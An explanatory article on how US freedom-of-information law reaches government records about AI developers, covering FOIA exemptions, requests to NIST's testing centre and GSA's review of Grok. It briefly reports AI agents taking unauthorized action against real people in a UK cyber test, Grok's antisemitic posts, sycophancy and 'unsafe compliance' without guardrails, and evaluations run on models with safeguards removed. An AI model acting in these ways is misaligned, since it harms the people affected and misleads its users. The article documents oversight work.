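# Public access to government records about AI companies under freedom of information laws

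## How freedom of information laws apply to AI companies

Freedom of information laws give the public a right to ask public bodies for their records. The main federal law in the United States is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966 and which covers only federal agencies. The states have their own laws for state and local bodies, and the European Union and Britain have theirs. FOIA's text in GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* requires an agency that receives a reasonable description of a record to make it "promptly available to any person". Requesters need not be citizens or give a reason. The agency may withhold only what fits one of nine exemptions.

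FOIA applies to government agencies, so a request sent to a private AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic has no legal force. This is true even when the company works for the government, apart from a narrow rule for records that a contractor keeps on an agency's behalf for records management. The public can obtain only agency records, which are documents that a public body created or obtained and controls at the time of the request.

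Government agencies hold many records about AI companies. When a developer lets a government laboratory test a model before release, there is an agreement, emails and perhaps test results. Sales to a department produce bids, contracts and invoices. Regulators collect incident reports and companies' answers to their questions, lobbyists send officials slides and draft wording, and unhappy customers complain to consumer protection agencies. Data centers need permits for power, water and air emissions, mostly from state or local bodies, so requests for those records usually fall under state law. The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers existing documents and does not require agencies to create new ones. If officials watch a demonstration on the company's own computers and nobody takes notes, a requester cannot use FOIA to get an account of what they saw.

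### Which bodies count as agencies

FOIA defines an agency to include executive departments, military departments, government corporations, independent regulatory agencies and any "other establishment in the executive branch". The definition excludes Congress and the federal courts. Most AI-related requests go to undisputed agencies, such as the Department of Commerce. It is harder to determine whether temporary commissions qualify, and the leading ruling on an AI body concerned one of these commissions.

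Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to review advances in AI and recommend policy. It had 15 members, 12 of them chosen by members of Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, complained that the Commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings without publishing an agenda or minutes. EPIC asked for the Commission's records, then sued. The government replied that the Commission was not an agency, because it only gave advice and had no substantial authority of its own.

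In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument, mainly because of the wording of the two statutes. Congress had described the Commission as an independent establishment "in the executive branch", which is nearly word for word FOIA's definition of an agency. In the same act, Congress had created a cybersecurity commission and expressly exempted it from FOIA, so it knew how to grant an exemption but had not granted one to the AI commission. McFadden added that the Commission would count as an agency even under the government's preferred test, since earlier cases had treated a body that investigates, evaluates and recommends as an agency.

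FOIA does not cover the White House Office. When Congress amended the law in 1974, the legislators who settled the final text wrote in their report that it should not apply to the President's immediate personal staff, or to units whose sole function is to advise and assist the President. The Supreme Court relied on that report in 1980. McFadden had misgivings about letting a committee report override a statute's plain words, but he followed the higher courts and noted that a commission inside the White House would have made "a much different case".

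FOIA covers some parts of the Executive Office of the President but not others. According to its *FOIA and Legal* page, the Office of the National Cyber Director accepts requests for its own records but does not process requests for the White House Office, a separate part of the Executive Office. Requesting White House information from another agency does not always work either. As McFadden recounted, a federal appeals court held in 2013 that Secret Service visitor logs were not agency records where they would disclose the appointment calendars of the President and close advisers. That rule would apply to a request for logs showing which AI executives visited the President.

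### One request, from filing to court

On August 7, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records* (2026) to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. The request listed six items. Three concerned the text and legal basis of the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release, and the companies involved. The other three concerned the terms of industry participation in GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, the companies taking part and the program's legal basis. A list like this meets the requirement to describe the records reasonably, and it gives the agency less to search than a request for everything about a named company.

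Fees depend on the type of requester. An agency may charge commercial requesters for searching, reviewing and copying. Journalists, scholars and noncommercial scientific institutions pay only for copying. Everyone else pays for searching and copying, but the first two hours of searching and the first 100 pages are free. Requesters can get a full waiver if disclosure would contribute significantly to public understanding of government operations and their interest is not primarily commercial. Protect Democracy requested the waiver, claimed news-media status as a fallback, and agreed to pay up to $100 if both failed.

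It also asked for expedited processing, which moves a request ahead of others in the queue. To qualify, a requester must certify a compelling need. This can be an imminent threat to someone's life or safety or, only for people primarily engaged in disseminating information, an urgency to inform the public about federal government activity. The agency has 10 calendar days to decide whether to expedite a request, so the deadline for the August 7 letter was August 17.

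Both of these privileges depend on what the government is doing. A requester who really wants to learn about an AI company's conduct therefore has to present the request as an inquiry into the government's dealings with the company. This is easy when an agency has reviewed or bought a model, but harder when it has merely received the company's paperwork.

The main time limit is 20 working days from the day the right office receives the request, or from 10 days after the agency's designated intake office first receives it, whichever is earlier. For a letter received on August 7, the limit fell on September 4. The agency may pause the count once to ask the requester for information, and again if it needs to settle a question about fees. In "unusual circumstances", such as a large volume of records or a need to consult another agency, it may add up to 10 working days by written notice. If it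 needs still longer, it must offer the requester a chance to narrow the request or agree on another timetable.

The agency must make a determination by then. A federal appeals court held in 2013 that this requires the agency to have gathered and reviewed the records and to tell the requester what it will release, what it will withhold and why, so a promise to search is not enough. The agency must then release the records promptly, but FOIA doesn't set a specific number of days for doing so.

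Before making its determination, the agency must make reasonable efforts to search for the records, including in electronic files. If it finds material from a company, it normally notifies the company and invites objections before releasing anything. Companies notified this way often invoke Exemption 4, as Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4* observes of government contractors. If the agency overrules the objection, the company can bring a reverse suit to block release. The requester has no right to see the company's objections and answer them before the agency decides.

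Staff then redact the exempt parts of the record. Under the duty of segregability, they must release everything they can reasonably separate from those parts. They must also mark how much they removed and under which exemption, unless the marking would itself cause the harm the exemption is meant to prevent.

A requester who gets a refusal has at least 90 days to file an administrative appeal with the head of the agency, who then has 20 working days to rule on it. The agency's own FOIA liaison or the Office of Government Information Services, part of the National Archives, can mediate, but only a federal district court can order a release. The judge considers the matter afresh, may read the disputed records in private, and requires the agency to justify each withholding. The agency usually does so by filing a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, which describes each withheld record and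 the exemption claimed for it. Protect Democracy asked for such an index in its first letter, but agencies rarely supply one before a lawsuit, and courts do not require them to. A requester who substantially prevails may recover legal fees, even if the agency changed its position before any judgment.

If the agency misses the 20-day limit, the requester may sue without first filing an administrative appeal, and the agency generally loses the right to charge search fees. The missed deadline does not itself entitle the requester to the records. The court can grant more time if the agency shows exceptional circumstances and due diligence. An ordinary, predictable workload does not qualify as exceptional unless the agency is making reasonable progress on its backlog.

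If an agency is late in deciding whether to expedite a request, the requester can seek judicial review of that delay separately, before the main time limit expires. Protect Democracy could therefore ask a judge for an injunction on September 1, three days before that limit ran out.

EPIC had taken the same path in 2019. It requested records from the Defense Department in February. Six days later, the department acknowledged the request, gave notice of unusual circumstances and refused to expedite it. EPIC appealed the refusal but received no answer. In September it requested records from the Commission itself, received only an acknowledgement, and sued after 16 days. McFadden denied a preliminary injunction because EPIC had not shown irreparable harm, and later counted at least three apparently missed deadlines across the two bodies. On December 20, EPIC (2019) reported that the government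 had told the court the Defense Department would disclose records within four to six weeks, about eleven months after the first request.

### Five exemptions that matter for AI

Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified in the interest of national defense or foreign policy. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed with its lawsuit, the executive order behind the model-review framework provides for classifying the benchmarking method that determines which models fall under review. Exemption 1 would apply to a request for that method. Protect Democracy argues that the order does not provide for classifying the rest of the framework.

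Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold records that another statute protects from disclosure. That statute must either leave the agency no discretion or set particular criteria for withholding, and if Congress passed it after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, it must cite the exemption by paragraph number. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a likely example. Its disclosure protections cover threat information that companies share with the government, and GOLD EAGLE relied on them for reports from AI developers. The protections were due to lapse on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed them, so an Exemption 3 claim can depend on the renewal of a statute that has little to do with AI.

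Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, such as a developer's unpublished account of how it trained a model. Exemption 5 protects internal government memos that the other side in a lawsuit could not normally obtain. It covers lawyers' advice and deliberations before a decision, so a draft in which Commerce staff debate whether export law allows them to suspend a model would probably qualify. The protection for deliberations ends after 25 years.

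Exemption 7 lets agencies withhold records compiled for law enforcement, but only if release could cause one of six listed harms, such as interfering with enforcement proceedings or exposing a confidential source. A consumer protection agency investigating a chatbot can use this exemption to withhold the company's answers while the case is open. The justification weakens once the case closes, and the agency may then rely on Exemption 4 instead.

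### When company information is confidential

Exemption 4 of the federal Freedom of Information Act bears most directly on what companies tell the government. It covers trade secrets and a much larger class of commercial or financial information. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the federal appeals court in Washington defines "trade secret" narrowly, as a secret and commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device used in making a product. The same court held that information on how an airbag performs, as opposed to how the manufacturer makes it, is not a trade secret. By analogy, a model's training recipe could be a trade secret, but its score on a safety test could not. The score might still fall into the second category if it is commercial or financial, comes from outside the federal government, and is privileged or confidential.

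Courts usually find the first condition easy to meet because the company needs only a commercial interest in the information. But a record is not commercial just because releasing it would embarrass the company or harm its reputation. One court held in 2018 that a description of a corporate compliance program was commercial, while another refused in 2021 to hold the same for a description of Volkswagen's program. This disagreement matters for AI developers because their internal safety procedures look a good deal like compliance programs. Company names are also contested. In 2015, a court let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of participants in a pilot security program, but in 2023 the appeals court in Washington found that the Justice Department had not shown why certain contractors' names were commercial.

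The second condition could matter a great deal for government testing of AI, because information that the government generates itself does not come from a person outside it. In 1969 a court held that Exemption 4 did not cover data from hearing aid tests that the Veterans Administration had run with its own staff and equipment, even though the makers had supplied the devices. A federal laboratory that runs its own tests on a company's model is in much the same position. However, a government summary of company data remains protected, and in 2004 an appeals court extended protection to inspectors' own observations of the weight, color and sugar content of raisins at a private plant. Whether the exemption protects a given passage of a test report would probably depend on how far that passage relies on what the company supplied.

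The third condition, confidentiality, changed in 2019. Before then, under a 1974 ruling, *National Parks*, information was confidential if releasing it would impair the government's ability to obtain such information in future or substantially harm the company's competitive position. In 1992 the appeals court in Washington confined that test to information companies had to submit. For voluntary submissions, it asked only whether the company customarily kept the information from the public.

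*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food-stamp payments each year. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the sums. After a two-day trial, a judge found the predicted competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release them. The department chose not to appeal, so a grocers' trade group intervened and took the case to the Supreme Court.

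The Court discarded the competitive-harm test because it found no basis for it in the words of the statute. It held that "confidential" still means what it meant in 1966, which is private or secret. Commercial information therefore qualifies at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. This standard is much easier for a company to meet, because an AI developer no longer has to show that a rival could profit from its safety report. The public's interest in reading the report is not part of the test.

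The first half of the test still requires evidence. Courts look for access controls, confidentiality agreements and restrictive markings, and have rejected agency statements based on hearsay about companies' practices. Material that a developer has already published in a model's documentation cannot meet this part of the test.

The second half of the test is less settled. The stores had received an assurance of confidentiality, so the Court did not need to decide whether one is always necessary. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider the point in every case. It says an assurance can be express, as in a regulation or a letter, or implied, as by a long practice of protecting similar records. A notice that the agency will publish the information defeats a claim of confidentiality, and what the government pays a supplier will often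 be hard to call confidential. Judges in Washington have treated a missing assurance as one factor among several, while other judges have assumed that an assurance is necessary and then found one. A voluntary testing agreement that promises secrecy would satisfy either approach, so the agency has considerable influence over what the public can later obtain.

Some of the old inquiry into harm has returned through a different provision. Since 2016, an agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest protected by an exemption, or if another law prohibits release. Courts apply this rule to Exemption 4 but disagree about what counts as harm. The trial court in Washington asks agencies to explain how release would, for example, do genuine harm to the company's business and so discourage others from submitting similar information. The federal appeals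 court in New York also looks for harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. A California trial court treated the loss of confidentiality as sufficient harm, an interpretation under which the 2016 rule adds almost nothing to Exemption 4.

It can also be argued that the requirement to show harm does not apply here at all. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose certain business information without legal authority, and Mondaq cites an appeals court ruling that the Act covers the same information as Exemption 4. If so, the Act always prohibits releasing information that falls under the exemption, and the agency never has to show harm. Decisions that require agencies to show harm are hard to reconcile with this argument. The practical course for a requester is to press the agency to specify which passage would cause harm, which competitor would benefit,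 and what loss would result.

### What a minimal response means

The least informative reply is an acknowledgement alone, which confirms that the agency has the request and usually supplies a tracking number. The Office of the National Cyber Director also told Protect Democracy that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Neither reply is a determination, so the requester can go to court once the time limit has passed.

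A "no records" response is a determination, and the requester can appeal it by arguing that the search was inadequate. The response does not necessarily mean that the records don't exist. The agency may have searched the wrong office, the company may have shown officials a document without leaving a copy, or another body may hold the file. EPIC first asked the Defense Department, and a hearing later revealed that the Commission was more likely to have what it wanted. More rarely, the records may relate to a criminal investigation whose target is unaware of it. In that case, the text of FOIA on GovInfo lets the agency treat the records as outside the law if revealing their existence could interfere with the case. The requester then gets the same reply as if no records existed.

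Sometimes an agency will neither confirm nor deny that records exist. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in the 1970s to raise a Soviet submarine. An agency may respond this way only if the fact that a record exists is exempt from disclosure, as it might be if someone asked an intelligence agency whether it had bought access to a particular AI model. It cannot do so if that fact has already been officially acknowledged.

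Even a fully redacted release confirms that the records exist, and it normally shows their length and the exemption claimed. The requester can also challenge the redactions as too broad, because a document's date and letterhead are rarely exempt. After a partial release, the dispute narrows to particular passages. For example, if an agency releases a contract's dates and signatures but withholds its prices, the requester can appeal over the prices alone.

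## Requests to the US AI Safety Institute and its successor

The federal government tests AI models itself, and records of those tests are probably the most direct evidence about AI developers that a FOIA request could obtain. Many of the records belong to a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST answers FOIA requests for the unit. The Biden administration set up the unit as the US AI Safety Institute after its 2023 executive order on AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so a request that uses only one name may miss files kept under the others.

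### Agreements and evaluations

In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

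Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson confirmed to the news site Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic arrangements were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). NIST should therefore hold the texts of at least seven agreements: the two originals from 2024, their two replacements and the three new ones. Its announcements summarize the terms but do not reproduce them.

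The May announcement also reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on advanced models that the developers had not released. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Staff from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Its members come from agencies including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Security Agency, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Some of these agencies may have their own copies of results, so a requester can write to them as well as to NIST.

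### What CAISI has published

The public has seen only a small share of this work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists a joint US-UK evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model, published in December 2024. In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that CAISI had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security issues in their systems. However, it referred readers to the companies' own blog posts for the resulting improvements, so the developers decided how much of the government's findings to describe.

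CAISI has been much more open about Chinese models. It published reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In July 2026 it released *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on another Chinese model. NIST's online summary, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), compares the model's abilities with those of named OpenAI and Anthropic models and finds that its safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of US models. Part of the difference in openness may be legal, because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so CAISI could test it without promising the developer anything.

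### The restrictions of mid-2026

Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters on May 11, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the link to the May 5 announcement led to an error message and later to CAISI's general website. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately explain why the announcement had been removed.

On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down. The article, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, also reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on June 2. A White House spokeswoman's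 statement to the newspaper neither confirmed nor denied this. Reuters had itself seen that the page was gone, but the account of who gave the orders comes from the Journal's sources. A June 26 letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the administration to let CAISI publish, but it cites the Journal and so does not corroborate the report.

Whatever officials ordered, publication did not stop completely. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared on July 17. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed six days later and covered a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The halt may have ended within weeks, or it may never have applied to foreign models.

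On November 8, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research". That claim is too broad if "research" includes guidance, because by December 5 NIST had announced advice on responding to incidents and was inviting comments on a CAISI draft about measuring how much AI systems help their users. The news list that includes those items shows no model evaluation later than the one of Kimi K3, but it also omits the GLM-5.2 assessment, so there may be others it doesn't include.

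The underlying records remain subject to FOIA after a web page is taken down. NIST has officially acknowledged the agreements, so it would struggle to justify a Glomar response, which refuses to confirm or deny that records exist. A requester could also ask for the instruction to remove the page, most obviously from NIST and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Exemption 5 might cover discussion before the decision, but would be a weaker ground for withholding a final order.

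In the same Associated Press story, two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. If the work itself moved into the White House Office, FOIA would not cover new records held only there. Copies in NIST's files would still be agency records.

### Three requests to NIST

On April 15, 2024, the journalist Todd Feathers asked NIST for agendas and minutes from the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which brought outside organizations together with the institute. The consortium's first members, as listed by NIST (2024), included Amazon, Anthropic and Apple, along with a university, a bank and a trade union body. Feathers filed the request, *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas* (Feathers, 2024), through MuckRock, a website that sends records requests and posts the correspondence. The request covered every meeting held or planned,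 including those of the steering committee and working groups. Feathers set the cutoff at the date when NIST processed the request, so that it would also cover meetings held in the meantime.

NIST sent two letters, then an interim response with documents, then another letter. MuckRock marks the request as completed. The posted emails are undated, but the names of the image files in the interim email contain what looks like a computer timestamp for June 13, 2024. If the email was sent that day, the first documents arrived after about two months, roughly twice the normal time limit. The emails do not give the number of pages released or mention whether NIST withheld anything.

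The request for the consortium's meeting minutes is the only one of the three known to have produced documents. It was also the easiest to grant, because minutes are meant to be circulated and a company can hardly claim that remarks it made in front of competitors were private. For the same reason, the minutes are unlikely to contain much that a developer would want to keep from the public.

The second request was for far more sensitive material. On July 23, 2024, in *AI disclosures*, Aaron Holmes (2024) asked NIST for "information, reports, and records" that companies had sent to the Commerce Department under section 4.2 of the 2023 executive order. That section required companies to tell the government if they were developing or intended to develop models or computing clusters above certain thresholds of computing power. The request covered all such records from October 2023 onward from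 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any other company that had reported.

The reply was due on August 20. NIST emailed a reply with an attachment on July 25, two days after the request, according to the same kind of timestamp. A reply that quick was probably an acknowledgement, although NIST could also have been reporting that it had no such records. The final outcome and any page count are not public.

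Holmes may have written to the wrong office. The order gave the task to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department usually runs compulsory industry surveys through the Bureau of Industry and Security, not NIST. A "no records" answer from NIST would therefore have been weak evidence that companies had not filed reports.

Even the right office would have had strong grounds to refuse. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Section 705 of that law lets the government demand information from companies. It forbids officials to disclose this information if the president deems it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment. The president can lift the ban only by determining that withholding the information is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully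 violates the ban can be imprisoned for up to a year.

This rule protects a company more than Exemption 4 does, because the company only has to ask for confidentiality, not prove that it normally keeps the information private. The rule appears to fit Exemption 3, since it sets particular criteria for withholding and predates the 2009 citation requirement. If it does, the agency would not have to show that disclosure would cause harm either.

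A requester's best reply would be to question whether Commerce used section 705 to get the reports. The confidentiality rule covers information obtained under that section, so the department would have to show that it did not simply accept what companies volunteered. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty but did not change the status of reports the government already held.

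The third request, filed on March 7, 2025 by the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), concerned speech rather than dangerous capabilities. It asked for all communications between the institute's staff and anyone at a consortium member that contained "misinformation", "disinformation", "malinformation", "harmful bias" or words beginning with "homogeniz", or that had "bias" in the same paragraph as terms such as "AI", "model" or "systems". A second item sought every other document the institute held that met the same conditions. Both items covered January 1, 2023 to January 20, 2025. The group said in its press release, *ADF asks Commerce Dept if Biden admin pressured AI developers* (2025), that it was investigating whether NIST had unlawfully suppressed speech in AI development.

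There is no known public response to the request, and so no page count. The request's wording would have made a quick response difficult. "Bias" is an ordinary technical word in AI measurement, and a laboratory that evaluates models will use it near "model" or "systems" in many documents that have nothing to do with political speech. The date range also starts months before the executive order that led to the institute's creation. However, the letter's request that NIST send responsive documents even if fully redacted is worth copying, because it would at least show how many there were.

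### Later attempts

No request for a CAISI evaluation of a particular model, or for the text of an agreement with a developer, is publicly known, though someone may have filed one privately. The closest known request, Protect Democracy's from August 2026, sought the White House framework for reviewing models, not CAISI's test results. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also asked for records of how the agency handled the request, including the places and people it searched and any questionnaires staff completed about their files. Such records would help a requester challenge a "no records" answer, particularly when the unit involved has changed its name twice and shares work with several departments.

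Members of Congress have also had trouble getting information from the Commerce Department. In October 2026, House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) quoted a letter from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, which oversees NIST. She complained that the department had not produced a single document or formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint covered the department as a whole. As a member of the minority, Lofgren cannot issue a subpoena alone, whereas anyone who files a FOIA request can sue once the time limit passes.

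### Obstacles to releasing an evaluation

The first obstacle to a request for one of CAISI's evaluations of an American model would be that the testing is voluntary. No statute requires developers to take part, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that CAISI's own responsibilities, including managing its agreements with developers, are not written into law. A company that dislikes what NIST releases can stop supplying models, so NIST has a practical reason to side with the company on whether Exemption 4 applies, whatever a court might decide.

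Results that government staff produce with their own tests may fall outside Exemption 4, as the hearing aid data did in 1969. But an agency could have another basis for withholding them if the tests were done under a cooperative research and development agreement, which federal laboratories often use to work with companies. The statute behind these agreements lets a laboratory withhold, for up to five years, results produced by its own staff that would have been confidential commercial information if a company had supplied them. NIST has announced that CAISI signed one of these agreements with OpenMined, a nonprofit. It described the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda of understanding, which does not settle whether this protection applies. This is a good reason to request the agreements before the evaluations, because the agreements would show their legal basis and any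 promise of secrecy.

The May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments, and Exemption 1 would cover properly classified results. But according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's role under its voluntary agreements is to lead unclassified evaluations. An agency cannot use Exemption 1 to withhold an unclassified report merely because it concerns national security. If the administration shifts testing to the classified process that Executive Order 14409 created, requesters will be able to make this argument for fewer new results, but the older unclassified ones will remain in NIST's files.

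### Whether the findings should be public

The main argument for secrecy is that test results can help attackers. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing the Journal's report, connects the halt with growing concern that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. An evaluation may contain working attack code, or the prompts that got a model past its safeguards. Publishing this material before the developer has fixed the weakness would be reckless, and some weaknesses may have no complete fix.

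Companies' willingness to take part also matters. Developers share unreleased models, sometimes without their safeguards, and would probably share less if they expected the results to appear in the press. Yet they do not seem to want secrecy. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI with more resources, and both OpenAI and Anthropic chose to write about what CAISI's testers had found. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* also publicly describes the company's partnership with CAISI.

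Those who favor publication can reply that a report's methods, dates and conclusions can usually be separated from its dangerous details. The Kimi K3 assessment is good evidence for this. It names the tests, explains their limits and reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It also reports that the leading models achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. CAISI and UK AISI had disabled safeguards on the US models for these tests, but they published the results without the exploits. The text gives the US scores as group averages and does not name the models.

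Budd, arguing from the right, asked that CAISI's work be published "to the extent possible" because open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. In August 2026, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its limits on access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they similarly asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. UK AISI has published an incident report about AI agents that took unauthorized action against real people and organizations during one of its own cyber tests.

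Removing sensitive details from a record does not always make the rest safe to release. An attacker can use a score alone to choose a model, and even the date of a test could reveal a company's plans for an unreleased model. Both concerns weaken once the model is on sale and its developer has advertised what it can do. NIST would therefore find it much harder to refuse in full a request for the test dates, benchmark names and overall conclusions on one released model than a request for all 40 or so evaluations. It would also have fewer pages to review.

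## The federal safety review of Grok

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges purchases for the rest of the federal government. Like CAISI, it tests AI models, but with the more practical aim of finding out whether government employees can safely use a product that GSA is about to offer them. Its staff reached two conclusions about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, that are hard to reconcile. An official described the favorable conclusion to a reporter in September 2025, and the unfavorable one leaked five months later.

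### From the July posts to the 42-cent agreement

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social media platform X. Someone had apparently added an instruction not to shy away from certain claims to its system prompt. A system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before any user's question. xAI apologized and blamed a code update. GSA was already considering a deal with xAI.

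Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, explained the agency's test method the next month in FedScoop's *Government coders studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. A new safety team was red-teaming the models, or deliberately attacking them to see how they fail. The team ran a model without a system prompt, then with an ordinary one, then with a "negative" one. A model could pass in one setting and fail in another. Whitman planned to take the results for Grok 3 and Grok 4 together to a safety board and ask whether they met its standards.

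Meanwhile, the deal seemed to collapse. WIRED's sources believed that GSA had dropped it because of the hateful posts, according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. The reseller Carahsoft no longer listed xAI among its federal offerings, although a contract file on its website was marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25". GSA did not confirm a withdrawal, saying only that nobody should read a model's absence from its offerings as "a final determination".

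On September 25, GSA (2025) announced an agreement with xAI after all. Any agency could buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents in total until March 2027. The announcement did not mention a safety review or any limits on use. A GSA official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025) that the safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systemic bias, tried to reproduce the July failures and looked for their root cause. The official said the office of the Chief Data Officer had then determined that Grok 4 could be used within the safety team's guidelines. The official gave no scores, did not explain the guidelines and did not mention any test of Grok 4 Fast.

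GSA was selling Grok to other agencies but still did not offer it on USAi, its own platform, where federal employees try out models from several companies. Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok* attributed Grok's absence from USAi to continuing safety tests.

### The leaked report

On February 27, 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* disclosed a GSA report on Grok's safety problems, which a team studying AI had circulated to the agency's top officials. The News International's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff* quotes the main finding, that Grok 4 did not meet the "safety and alignment expectations" for general use across the government. The team also described the model as sycophantic (too ready to please its user) and easily corrupted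 by biased data. It saw "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" in the failures, which were not confined to unusual cases.

The findings had probably taken shape by the end of 2025. In late December and early January, GSA's head, Ed Forst, warned White House officials about Grok in nearly the same terms as the findings, according to The Insider's *WSJ*, a Russian-language summary of the Journal's article. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, called an xAI executive, who told her the company was working on the problems, and she accepted the answer. GSA's staff could not use Grok for several months.

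The agreement remained in place. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, told the Journal that the agency had followed its procedures and would "maintain our determination to keep it on schedule". "Schedule" probably refers to the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalog of standing contracts, rather than a timetable.

### Whether the two reviews conflict

Both reviews covered Grok 4, but possibly in different setups or for different uses. The September determination allowed use within guidelines. The leaked report concerned general federal use, and its harshest passage was about configurations without guardrails. Both reviews could be correct if Grok 4 behaved acceptably under a strict system prompt and badly without one. Fast Company reported that GSA had written suggested prompts that government users could use to instruct chatbots to stay neutral and never knowingly make false statements.

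This explanation helps GSA less than it might seem to, because the agreement opened Grok to every federal agency at once, which sounds much like general federal use. Much depends on whether agencies received the model with protections already on. According to a Daily Kos opinion piece that draws on the Journal, *Elon Musk's awful AI scores another win, courtesy of Donald Trump*, Gruenbaum assured Wiles that the government platform was separate from the public one. But a separate platform can run the same model with the same weaknesses.

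The timing of the team's conclusion also matters. If it came before September 25, officials signed the agreement against their own experts' advice. If it came later, the testers had found problems in continued testing that they missed or underrated in the first round. The second account fits the reports of continuing tests better, but only dated copies of both documents could confirm it. The copies would also need to show which version of Grok 4 the testers used, how they accessed it and which system prompt they used.

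### Public Citizen's requests

The advocacy group Public Citizen had opposed the agreement from early on. In *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI*, Branch (2025) argued on the group's behalf that the agreement broke the government's own binding rules on AI safety and neutrality. In July 2026 the group sent FOIA requests to GSA and to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets AI policy for the executive branch. Public Citizen said it wanted to learn whether the government had followed its own standards and whether officials had raised or disregarded internal concerns about Grok.

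The letter to OMB, Public Citizen's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), is dated July 14 and covers records from January 1, 2023 onward. It asks for "all final records" in five groups:

- compliance determinations and completed reviews of Grok
- guidance and other documents on agencies' use of it
- records of OMB's part in approving its purchase or deployment
- messages conveying OMB's final decisions to or from GSA, the White House science office and three departments
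- OMB's communications with xAI about government use

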